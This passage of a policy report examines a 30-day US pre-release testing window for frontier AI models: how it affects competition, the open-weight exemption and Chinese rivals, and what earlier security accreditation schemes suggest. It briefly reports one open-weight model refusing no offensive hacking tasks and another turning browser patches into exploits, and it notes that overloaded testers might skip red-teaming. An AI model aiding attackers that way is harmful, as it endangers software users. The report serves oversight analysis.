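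The rival must also be able to serve the customers it attracts. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights partly solves this, since other companies can then run the model on their own machines. Moonshot may earn less from those users, but the American leader still loses them.

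Not every customer needs the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has an interest in this result, but the point is sensible. A customer who wants a cheap model for short jobs may not notice a 30-day delay in the release of the most capable models.

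Finally, a lost customer may come back. Tunguz found that AI models kept between under 10% and about 40% of their customers after five months, compared with roughly 90% for business software. When customers switch this easily, a delayed developer loses them quickly but can also win them back more easily. A leading developer would probably lose only some weeks of business to a single window. Repeated windows have a lasting effect, because if every new model from the leaders waits 30 days and no model from their followers does, the followers will always be 30 days closer than they would otherwise have been.

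### Why delays would be unequal

The order gives every developer the same maximum of 30 days, but developers can still lose different amounts of time and money.

#### Fixed costs

A developer in the window needs staff to deal with officials, engineers to prepare special versions of the model, and computing power for the tests. Much of this costs the same whatever the company's size. If these fixed costs were $5 million per model, they would equal 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million.

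These figures mostly don't support the usual conclusion that regulation favours big companies, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, which a company with $50 million in revenue can rarely afford to train. The likely loser is a well-funded newcomer with one frontier model and few sales. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gain a little by comparison because they can spread the cost over far more customers. Developers that stay below the threshold also gain, because they pay nothing.

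#### Unpublished rules

A developer that has read the framework can prepare what testers will ask for and run its own tests during the review, so it might lose only ten days. A developer that hasn't read it might spend two weeks finding out what officials want and then wait the full 30 days, losing 44 days. The 34-day difference is about 70% of the typical lead between rival developers of closed models.

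The companies that attended the August briefing gain from this, and closed developers that were not invited lose. Semafor noted before the meeting that excluded companies could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. Even some open-weight developers did not know whether they could submit a model, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). This distortion would be the easiest to fix, since the government would only have to publish a seven-page document.

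#### Queues

If three developers submitted models on the same day and a single team tested them one at a time, spending 30 days on each, the developers would wait 30, 60 and 90 days. This would comply with the order, which doesn't limit how long a developer can wait for testing to begin. The last developer would wait 60 days longer than the first, which is more than the typical lead between rivals with closed models.

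If three developers have models ready and the government tests them one at a time for 30 days each, the developer that submits first gains an advantage because it can release first. That will often be a large developer, because it releases models frequently and has staff in Washington who know when the testers are free. A newcomer that releases one model a year has no such routine. Testing all three models at once would remove the problem but would take three times as many testers. If the government can't hire them, it could give each model ten days instead of 30, though it would learn less about each.

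#### Discretion

Officials could also clear one model and hold another for no technical reason. The Center for American Progress gave the hypothetical example of a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

The Fable 5 withdrawal shows how much a rival stands to gain when officials act against only one developer. Fable 5 scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on sale since April, scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. A business that lost Fable 5 on Friday night could switch to an equally capable model on Saturday morning. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, stressed that Anthropic's models went offline because of the government, not for technical or business reasons.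 Before signing a contract, a customer can check a supplier's outage record more easily than it can predict the supplier's relations with the Commerce Department.

Official discretion helps developers with good political connections at the expense of those without them. Uncertainty also hurts developers that officials end up treating fairly, because they can't promise customers or investors a launch date. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* advised companies to write into their contracts who bears the cost if a review delays a model. A large developer can absorb that cost more easily than a start-up.

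#### Sales to trusted partners

The order doesn't stop a developer from charging trusted partners for early access. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, the groups to which Anthropic and OpenAI gave early access often included major business customers. If such partners normally bring in 20% of a developer's sales, the developer would lose about 40 days of sales over a 30-day government-only stage and a 13-day trusted-partner stage, instead of the 43 it would lose without sales to partners.

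That saving is small. The developer probably benefits more when a bank or power company builds the new model into its systems before it can try a rival's. This helps developers with many large customers in infrastructure and security and hurts those that sell mainly to consumers and small businesses.

The partners also gain, because a security firm with early access can improve its products weeks before a competitor that officials left off the list. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the government's role in choosing partners as a shift of power away from the technology companies. By choosing partners, officials also give some firms an advantage over others in markets that have little to do with AI development, even when they only want to improve security.

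#### Looking government-approved

Customers may infer that a reviewed model is safer, even though the White House issues no certificate and denies that it approves releases. TechTarget suggested that taking part could increase trust in a supplier but annoy customers who dislike government oversight. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would steer buyers towards "government-approved" closed models. If they are right, developers of covered models will gain at the expense of open-weight developers, who can't obtain the same status.

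Government review has probably had little effect so far on which models customers choose, because the government doesn't announce which models it has reviewed and ordinary customers can't find out. It could matter more to a defence contractor or a large bank, which can ask a supplier privately whether officials have tested its model and may have to justify its choice to its own regulators.

### The exemption for open-weight models

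The reported exemption for open-weight models affects competition more than any of these details, because it determines which rivals can release without waiting. People disagree about whether it helps the developers it exempts.

The simplest argument for exempting open-weight models is that it spares American developers delay and expense. These developers are already well behind the best Chinese one. By Raschka's figures, Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days in early December. The US government can't make Moonshot, Kimi's developer, wait, so anyone who wanted an unreviewed model could still download Kimi. A 30-day window for open-weight models would therefore apply mostly to American ones, and would increase the gap to 114 days.

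Twenty-five technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM, asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, Rigsby reports in *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models*. In their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies argued that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem and not on one frontier model. Some signatories would benefit directly. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs a model, and open weights let many more companies run one.

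Nolan reported that some open-weight developers think being left out of a pre-release window could be worse for them than being covered, because customers may prefer models that officials have reviewed. The government could address this concern by letting open-weight developers request a test without agreeing to delay their launch. They would then have a result to show customers, if the government allowed them to publish it.

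The security argument against the exemption is more serious. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that its more capable successor, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The exemption thus excludes models that attackers can use without any safeguards.

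The lag in hacking ability reduces the danger, because attackers who rely on open-weight models get a given skill months after a closed model has shown it. If the lag is six months, defenders will have had a closed model with that skill for about 180 days, compared with 13 days in a trusted-partner stage. Testers also don't need early access to study an open-weight model that is no better than last spring's closed ones, because they can download it on the day it comes out. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July.

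For now, the exemption probably does more good than harm, but that could change quickly. UK AISI's lower estimate of the lag is only four months, and the lag was shrinking. The worst case would be an open-weight model that was better at hacking than any other model, because nobody would have had time to prepare. Limiting the exemption to models below the order's threshold would guard against that, at least for American developers, but no version of the US window would do much about a Chinese model.

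#### What Chinese developers gain

Chinese developers gain whenever a window delays a leading American developer but not them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the American restrictions could slow innovation in the United States and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

A 30-day head start would help Moonshot, but perhaps less than its prices do. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and that advantage remains after a window ends. Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity limits what it can gain in any one month. China's filing rule can also delay Moonshot's launches there, though not abroad.

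The June export controls may have helped Chinese developers more than the window has. Companies in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia saw the US government cut off foreigners' access to a leading American model in one evening. They can keep a copy of an open-weight model on their own servers, where no government can switch it off remotely. For them, the risk of losing a model altogether probably matters more than a month's delay in getting the next version.

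### Whether windows entrench the largest developers

All the publicly known delays have affected two large developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, although critics on both left and right, such as the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warn that the US scheme could entrench the largest AI companies. OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6, about a quarter of a typical seven-week lead. Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, nearly two-fifths of such a lead.

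The reported definition of a covered model also helps followers, because only state-of-the-art models have to wait. Defined this way, the window holds back the first developer to reach a new level of capability more than it keeps new companies out of the market. Companies just behind the leaders, such as Meta and SpaceX, would benefit most.

If officials never raised the threshold in the order's own text, more developers would cross it each year through ordinary progress. By 2028 a fairly small company with a fraction of OpenAI's staff might face the same review. A fixed threshold is better for safety, but it is more likely to entrench incumbents unless officials make the review less burdensome for newcomers.

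OpenAI's complaint that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default is fairly weak evidence against the idea that it wanted protection from competition. The company objected to a process in which officials approved its customers, and by September it was calling for mandatory evaluation gates. A large company can dislike unpredictable delays and still want a predictable rule that a newcomer would struggle to meet.

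OpenAI also has a commercial reason to fear open-weight competition. Dean Ball wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's post attacking the order as a licensing regime, and by July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Krywko quotes him warning that the dominance of open weights might end in "full AI communism". A person can consistently oppose both licensing and a market in which the best models are free, but OpenAI would benefit if officials shared Ball's concern about open weights and ignored his objection to licensing.

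The big companies do not all want the same thing. Microsoft and Meta signed the letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not, and it published its own response, as Willison noted. A rule that favours closed models would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but Nvidia could lose some customers. These differences make it harder for the industry as a whole to capture the scheme, though one or two well-placed companies still could.

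### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied approval delays mostly in medicine, where companies need permission to sell and regulators keep good records. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Lacy Glenn Thomas, 1990) provides the closest precedent for a rule that entrenches large companies. It examined American drug companies after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Small companies' output of new drugs fell sharply. Large companies also faced higher costs, but they gained more from weaker competition than they lost. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't prove that a window hurts them overall. However, the drug rules applied to every company with a new drug, while the window reportedly exempts nearly every small AI developer.

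Studies differ on whether regulators take longer to review early products or later ones. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) found that the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ariel Dora Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in review than those that followed. Small companies were also less likely to build the first device of a kind, which fits the idea that they are least able to bear the wait.

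Devices are probably the better comparison, because a new frontier model, like a new kind of device, may have abilities for which there is no settled test. Stern's results suggest that a window would slow the leaders and discourage small companies from trying to lead, while benefiting followers. Stern also found that reviews became considerably shorter once the regulator published objective guidelines, and that the novelty of the technology made little difference. This suggests that much of a pioneer's delay comes from unclear rules and could be avoided, which is a good argument for publishing the US framework.

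Carpenter's earlier article, *Protection without Capture* (2004), showed mathematically that a regulator could approve established companies' products faster without being biased or corrupt, because it knew more about those companies. The same could happen with AI testers. By the time CAISI reviews its tenth OpenAI model, its staff will know how the company builds safeguards and whom to call when access fails. A newcomer's first review would take longer even if every official treated the company fairly. A difference in waiting times would therefore not prove favouritism, though it would delay the newcomer just as much whatever the cause.

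Privacy law offers evidence on how compliance affects competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) studied the suppliers of advertising and analytics tools to websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites used 15% fewer suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Websites seem to have dropped smaller suppliers first, perhaps because well-known ones looked safer. Cautious buyers could treat AI developers the same way if they saw government review as a sign of safety.

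None of these results measures the effect of a delay on AI developers. A drug company often has years of patent protection after approval, so it can recover from a delay of several months. A leading AI developer may have seven weeks before a competitor overtakes it, so a 30-day window would take up a much larger share of its lead. But the developer can launch another model two months later and win its customers back.

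On the evidence so far, a window seems more likely to disadvantage leading developers than to protect them. The studies suggest this could change if the rules covered small developers, stayed unpublished, and led buyers to treat review as a mark of quality. The US scheme already has one of these features.

### Data that would show an effect

The most useful data would be how long each developer waits. For every covered model, the government could publish the dates when the developer asked for a decision, the NSA made it, testers and partners each got access, and the model was released to the public. If the government waited six months to publish them, attackers would learn nothing of value. Anyone could then check whether companies wait longer if they are new, missed the August briefing or are out of favour with the administration. With only a small number of covered models a year, a difference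 of a few days would be hard to distinguish from chance, but a difference of a month would stand out.

These dates would not show when a developer would have launched without the window. To document that, the developer could record its planned launch date with an outside auditor before approaching the government. The developer would have some incentive to name an optimistic date, so the auditor would need to check it against internal schedules.

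The Fable 5 withdrawal is the best existing test of customer switching because it was sudden and affected everyone at once. Companies that resell access to many models could compare each customer's use before 12 June, during the 19 days without Fable 5, and in the months afterwards. If most customers returned in July, a short delay does little lasting harm. If they stayed with OpenAI or moved to an open-weight model, even a short delay can change who leads the market. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 overlapped with the last days of the withdrawal, so the most reliable comparison would use only the first two weeks of the withdrawal.

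Market shares are harder to interpret because they change for many other reasons. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that OpenAI lost its lead to Google and had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue from businesses by the spring, after Anthropic's coding tool became popular. All of that happened before the order. A rise in one company's share after June 2026 would be weak evidence of the window's effect unless it coincided with a rival's hold.

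Investment could show whether the window discourages newcomers. The window has not stopped them all. In the week of the August briefing, Nolan reported that four senior Google researchers were starting Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate scientific experiments with AI. The company has money from several investors, including Google's parent company, but may never build a covered model. A fall in funding for new frontier developers wouldn't settle the question, because rising training costs could also cause it. It would be better to compare start-ups that plan closed frontier models with those that plan open-weight ones. Both have to pay for training, but only the closed developers expect to go through the window. If investors began to favour open-weight start-ups after August 2026, and founders cited the review as a reason, that would be fairly good evidence that the window was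 affecting who enters the market.

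## What security accreditation predicts

The US government has examined commercial computer products for its own use since the 1980s. Agencies may buy a product once it receives accreditation, an official finding that it meets a security standard. The Orange Book, Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and FedRAMP are the four schemes with enough records to learn from. All had sensible aims, but each at some point struggled to keep up with the products it covered.

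### Who tests what

#### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the Defense Department wanted computers that people with different security clearances could safely share. In 1981 it set up a centre inside the NSA to evaluate commercial products, and in 1983 the centre published its criteria, known as the Orange Book. The grades ran from D, the lowest, to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user and keep a record of what they did. A B1 system also had to label its files by secrecy and stop uncleared users from reading the secret ones.

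NSA staff and a few government-funded research organisations evaluated the security of vendors' products, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*. A vendor first had to show that defence or intelligence agencies were likely to buy its product. About five evaluators then spent seven to ten days checking that the product and its documents were ready. Once they had finished, a team studied the design in detail and ran its own tests alongside the vendor's.

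The yearly figures in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, or about five a year. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran a security programme at Microsoft.

#### Common Criteria

The NSA's centre evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. A company that sold in the US and in one of those countries had to go through two evaluations. In the late 1990s, Common Criteria replaced these schemes with a shared standard. According to NIAP (2023), the partnership that runs the American part, 31 nations were using it by 2023.

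The vendor specifies what its product's protections should do and hires an accredited commercial laboratory to check that they do it. In the United States, validators in an NSA-managed body review the laboratory's work and issue the certificate. The certificate means that the product does what the vendor claimed, but the product may still be insecure.

Federal policy has required national security systems to use evaluated products since July 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). GAO reported that the number of evaluated products had grown from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation.

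In 2014 the American Common Criteria programme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and switched to testing specific features. The EU began applying its own version of Common Criteria in February 2025.

#### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is a standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encryption inside a larger product. An accredited laboratory tests the module, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the report. Agencies that need encryption have no real substitute for a current certificate.

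The move to the next version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, went badly. The programme began reviewing modules under it in 2022 and had finished 19 by February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process. The programme then offered provisional certificates for modules submitted before 2024.

Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 stopped counting for new federal purchases after 21 September 2026, although agencies can keep using those modules in existing systems. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* warned that vendors without a new certificate by then would in effect be unable to make new federal sales. Keyfactor sells security products and has a reason to stress the danger, but a vendor could lose sales just because the review of its replacement certificate was late, even if its module had not changed.

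#### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, set up in 2011, covers cloud services. The provider hires an approved assessor to test its security controls against a published list. A federal agency that wants the service reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk. The FedRAMP office, part of the General Services Administration (GSA), then checks the file and lists the service so that other agencies can rely on the same assessment. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports 300 authorised services and 92 in progress as of April 2023.

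The scheme changed quickly after that. GSA (2025) reported 114 authorisations by July of fiscal year 2025, more than twice the total for all of the previous year. That spring it also launched FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. The first pilot produced 12 authorisations from 26 submissions, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*. Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new route was due to open in August 2026 to applicants for Class A, B and C certifications. The older route, Rev5, remains available for now.

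#### Times and costs

The table gives the best available figures for an ordinary product. They come from different years, and none includes the cost of fixing everything an evaluation finds.

| Scheme | Who tests | Time | Cost to the vendor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | NSA staff and research organisations | About a year for C2 or B1, once the product is ready | No fee | National Computer Security Center |
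| Common Criteria | A laboratory the vendor chooses | About six months to prepare documents, then testing | Negotiated with the laboratory | GAO |
| FIPS 140-3 | An accredited laboratory | 18 to 30 months | $200,000 or more | ABI Research |
| FedRAMP | An assessor the provider hires | More than a year on average in 2024 | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Nextgov for time, GAO for cost |

The FIPS figures come from ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, and the FedRAMP time is a GSA estimate reported in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

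### Queues that outlast products

FIPS 140 has had the worst queue. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in the government's part of the process in late September 2025. The programme had issued seven validations in August and September combined, with about 15 staff by Lawlor's estimate. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years.

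Most of the delay in security accreditation is time spent waiting for the review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows 341 days in the government's process, including 250 before the review began. The sec-certs entry for an Amazon Web Services security module shows 329 days of waiting out of 377. The leading AI model typically holds first place for about seven weeks, so the lead could have changed hands seven times while Amazon waited for its certificate.

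The programme planned to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, partly by narrowing reviews of simple software modules. In May, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) described real progress, although Archer's company sells such modules. Laboratories and NIST are also working to automate the process, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. But according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, updated on 24 November 2026, officials still assign reports to reviewers "as resources become available".

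The other schemes had milder versions of the problem. The Orange Book centre advised vendors to have a C2 or B1 product ready for evaluation about eight months before its launch. Evaluation took about a year, so even a vendor that followed this advice got its grade about four months after launch. Under Common Criteria, ten of the 18 agencies that answered GAO's questions about buying evaluated products complained that the approved list did not have the latest versions, and seven of the 18 could not find a product they needed on it. Daniel Kent, a Cisco sales engineer, warned that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006).

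Money alone does not quickly fix a shortage of trained staff. The American Common Criteria programme lost about ten validators in the 2005 fiscal year, when five to seven new products were arriving every month. Training a replacement took 12 to 24 months. If CAISI received a much larger budget in January 2027, and AI testers took as long to train, the new staff would not be fully useful before 2028.

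#### When the clock starts

FedRAMP is the best evidence that a programme can recover from long delays. GSA estimated in August 2025 that authorisation took about five weeks, down from more than a year. FedRAMP (2025) reported at the end of September that it had eliminated its traditional backlog and cut final review to under 30 days.

FedRAMP's July 2025 update used the five-week figure for the final review of files that agencies had already approved. Before that review, a provider still had to prepare its documents, hire an assessor and persuade an agency to sponsor it. The improvement was real, but a provider starting from nothing in 2025 could not expect to finish in five weeks.

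GAO had found a similar disagreement over how long Common Criteria evaluations take. Vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate until they received it, while laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. The length of a pre-release window is ambiguous in the same way. In the hypothetical timetable, officials would keep to their 30 days, but the developer would wait 59.

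### Certificates for old versions

An evaluation covers one version of a product. If the vendor then fixes a security flaw, the customer may have to choose between the certified version and a safer, uncertified one.

All the schemes have looked for simpler ways to review changes to approved products. A vendor with a Common Criteria certificate could ask for a check of only the changes in a new version. Under the Orange Book, an analyst at the vendor studied the effect of each change and a government board approved the result. In 2025, FedRAMP began testing a new procedure for significant changes, which it expected would remove one of the largest barriers to government use of new technology.

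Checking only the changes would work for some parts of an AI product, such as a new filter or access to a new tool. It works much less well when the developer retrains the model. GAO noted that an evaluation could be smaller if a few parts of a program handled all the security functions, because evaluators could leave out the rest. Nobody can divide a model's weights that way, and training meant to make a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking. A retrained model therefore needs most of the original tests again, which is a good reason to automate as many of them as possible.

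### Paperwork and real attacks

Evaluators who are short of time or unsure what to look for tend to ask for documents. The Orange Book required very few for C2 and B1 products, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, and the engineers building the products did not use them.

The standard also grew in ways that vendors could not predict. In 1988 one participant in the centre's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors of closed AI models may face a similar problem, since the August framework reportedly applies to "state-of-the-art" models without clearly defining the term.

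Security accreditation did not reliably produce products that could withstand an attack. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and Lipner concluded that evaluated products had fared no better than others. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, 2012) describes a card payment terminal that was advertised as having passed Common Criteria evaluation, even though a criminal could tap it with a paper clip through a small hole in the case. The researchers asked for a copy of the certification report and were refused.

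FIPS 140 has had failures too, even though its laboratories test real modules. In 2009 researchers found the same fatal flaw in many encrypted USB drives that had passed the tests, according to Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations*. The software on the user's computer checked the password and then unlocked the drive with a code that never changed, so an attacker could skip the password and send the code.

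#### Flaws that evaluators did find

Evaluation nevertheless improved many products. Officials told GAO in 2006 that Common Criteria evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that held for all 127 products on the list, vendors made roughly 250 to 380 fixes. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited also thought the process had improved how they developed software, which would have helped even customers who didn't check for certification.

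These benefits are compatible with Lipner's conclusion. An evaluation that removes three flaws from a program with hundreds improves the program slightly, but attackers can still get in. The fixes were also selective, because a vendor could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic, told GCN (2007) that Common Criteria did some good but was "not cost-effective".

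That judgement is hard to check because the programme had not collected data on the flaws and fixes. Its officials blamed nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO recommended considering summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed. People outside government will need similar figures to know whether the pre-release window makes models safer. The government could publish, once a year, how many serious problems testers found and how many the developers fixed before launch.

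The window's one clear advantage over the older schemes is that its testers try to break the models. They may do less of this as more models arrive. A tester can read a developer's safety report in a day, but a serious attempt to get around a model's safeguards takes at least a week. If officials have five models to examine and enough testers for only two, the easiest way to meet the 30-day limit is to attack two and just read the safety reports for the other three.

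### What size buys

Accreditation is expensive enough to keep small companies out. Eight cloud providers gave GAO their FedRAMP costs, and one of them, a small business, had spent $3 million on its application, including changes to its systems. The estimates are rough because some providers counted staff time and others counted only the assessor's fee. But an expense of $3 million, which is trivial to a company like Microsoft, could be most of a start-up's annual budget.

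Experience also helps vendors get accredited. Laboratories told GAO that later Common Criteria evaluations could be faster and cheaper if the vendor had kept its documents up to date. FedRAMP applicants needed a sponsoring agency, and several had trouble finding one. A company that already sold to the government could ask an existing customer to sponsor it.

FedRAMP has tried to help small providers. It proposed a temporary route to authorization that requires no sponsor for those that submit a complete file by 16 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*. A draft memo from FSCAC, the programme's advisory committee, suggested letting small providers inherit approved security controls from large ones. That would save them a lot of work but tie them more closely to companies they may compete with.

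Larger companies do not always get through the queue faster. Amazon waited 329 days, longer than Intel, and both are very large. Their advantage was having plenty of other products to sell while they waited. Evaluation under the Orange Book was free, but complying with it was still expensive. Digital Equipment, one of the biggest computer makers of its day, cancelled a high-security product during evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

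A newcomer with a single AI model would have nothing to sell while it waited for the review, even if the government charged no fee.

### Priority lanes

When there are too few reviewers, someone has to decide which products to review first. The Orange Book centre accepted products with a likely market in defence and intelligence. At FedRAMP, a joint board of officials from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and GSA ranked applicants partly by how many agencies already used their services. This was a sensible use of scarce staff, but it favoured established companies.

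The government decided to close the joint board's route in July 2024. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that closing it before providing an alternative had created a bottleneck and left providers that had already invested in it "in limbo". Officials who revise the AI framework could avoid this by letting reviews already under way finish under the old rules.

FedRAMP's newest priority lane is for AI cloud services in 20x (FedTech, 2026), so some AI companies already wait less when they sell to agencies. For another pilot, FedRAMP (2025) chose participants through written and recorded proposals and published the names of those it accepted. It called the proposal from Confluent, a data company that had already been through the first pilot, "textbook quality". Experience helped here too, but rejected companies could study what had worked.

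Agencies and cloud providers described six main problems to GAO, and political favouritism was not among them. This is mildly reassuring, although companies that depend on officials' goodwill might not mention favouritism. FedRAMP's openness also makes it easier to spot. In July 2026 FedRAMP added a certification history to each product's public page, which is a useful precedent for publishing the dates of each AI model's review.

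### A proposal for independent assessors

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a plan by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for improving Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, no qualified outsider can catch it.

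Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They would act as third-party assessors, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as under FedRAMP. Liu concedes that another step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

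Under the plan, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", so an organisation would presumably qualify because of what it does, not because it is already a developer's customer.

#### How it compares with FedRAMP

Liu's plan avoids one important weakness of FedRAMP, which is that cloud providers hire their own assessors and so give them a reason to be lenient. Liu's centres would not depend on AI developers for money. A companion proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would extend this idea by accrediting and funding independent assessors more widely. CAISI and UK AISI have both tested models, though neither can test everything, so the proposal exaggerates when it describes AI safety claims as relying entirely on developers and the vendors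 they select.

In this respect the plan is closer to the Orange Book than to FedRAMP. MITRE staff helped write the Orange Book, and government-funded research organisations helped evaluate products against it. Their independence from vendors did not prevent vague standards, excessive paperwork or a pace of only five products a year. The centres would also be less independent of the Pentagon than of the developers, because they rely on government sponsors. An assessor with a large Defense Department contract might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong.

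Timing is an even bigger problem. If the centres received the hypothetical model on 20 January 2027 and took 20 days to test it, agencies would have ten days left before the government-only stage ended on 19 February. After its reforms, FedRAMP's final review took a little under 30 days, so agencies would have to work almost three times as fast on a less familiar product. Agencies and providers also told GAO that they had trouble getting timely answers from each other, and adding another organisation could make the delays worse.

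The centres would be more useful if they did most of their work before any model arrived. They could check whether the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability properly, try it on models that are already public, and report the results to the NSA and CAISI. During the window, they could test alongside the government instead of before it. This would provide most of the outside check that Liu wants without adding a second queue. Even so, the Software Engineering Institute may need extra staff because it already handles incoming reports for the Treasury's clearinghouse.

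The case for public partner criteria is stronger. Published requirements let a provider see what it has to do and challenge an assessor who asks for something else. FedRAMP's experience suggests that they don't guarantee good applications, since agencies complained that many providers did not understand the process. Criteria based on function would also be less likely than the joint board's ranking by existing demand to overlook a volunteer who maintains widely used software. NIST could publish such criteria without waiting for agreement on independent assessors.

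### Where the comparison fails

A pre-release window can delay every sale of a new model, whereas accreditation delays only sales to the government. Amazon could sell to ordinary customers throughout its 377 days in the FIPS process. If a company makes 5% of its sales to agencies that require a certificate, a 377-day delay holds up about 19 days' worth of its total sales. A 30-day window holds up all sales of the new model for 30 days, so it can do more commercial harm than the much longer accreditation delay.

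Slow accreditation also hurts the government, because its own staff have to work with old products. This creates pressure to speed up accreditation or ignore the rules. Fifteen of 24 agencies told GAO in 2019 that they did not always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 unauthorised services. Nine agencies were still using unauthorised services in late 2022. An agency that already has access to a new AI model during the window has much less reason to complain about delay, so the pressure to move faster has to come from developers and their customers.

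Accreditation also has a different purpose, which is to test whether a product can protect itself and its users. A product that fails doesn't get a certificate, but the vendor can usually fix the problem. The window's benchmark tests whether a model is dangerous to other people. A model that does very well at hacking enters the government-only stage, and its developer can't easily remove that ability.

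The window's biggest advantage over FIPS certification is its time limit. A vendor without a FIPS certificate has to wait until the review ends, but a developer in the window may, on paper, release its model after 30 days even if testers have not finished. This rules out a five-year backlog as long as officials and developers both treat the limit as binding. The limit does not cover time spent before the clock starts, and developers would find it hard to refuse an informal request for another two weeks.

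A government shutdown would be a good test of the limit on the government-only stage. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days and delayed FedRAMP's pilots. Lawlor reported that FIPS reviewers counted as essential staff but the people who processed vendors' fees did not. If the next shutdown began on the day testers received a new model, the whole stage could pass before they returned to work. The order's text would then allow the developer to give the largely untested model to trusted partners. Officials would probably ask the developer to wait, and if it agreed, the delay would no longer have a fixed limit.

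## What reviews and purchases of dual-use technology predict

The government also reviews some dual-use technology because it works well and an adversary might use it. These reviews are a closer comparison than accreditation for the worry about AI models that are good at hacking. The government's record as a buyer is also relevant, because a large customer can shape an industry without banning anything.

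### The 30-day wait for encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks rely on it, and foreign armies use it to hide their messages from the NSA. The United States therefore reviews some encryption products before companies may export them. This review is the closest match to the pre-release window.

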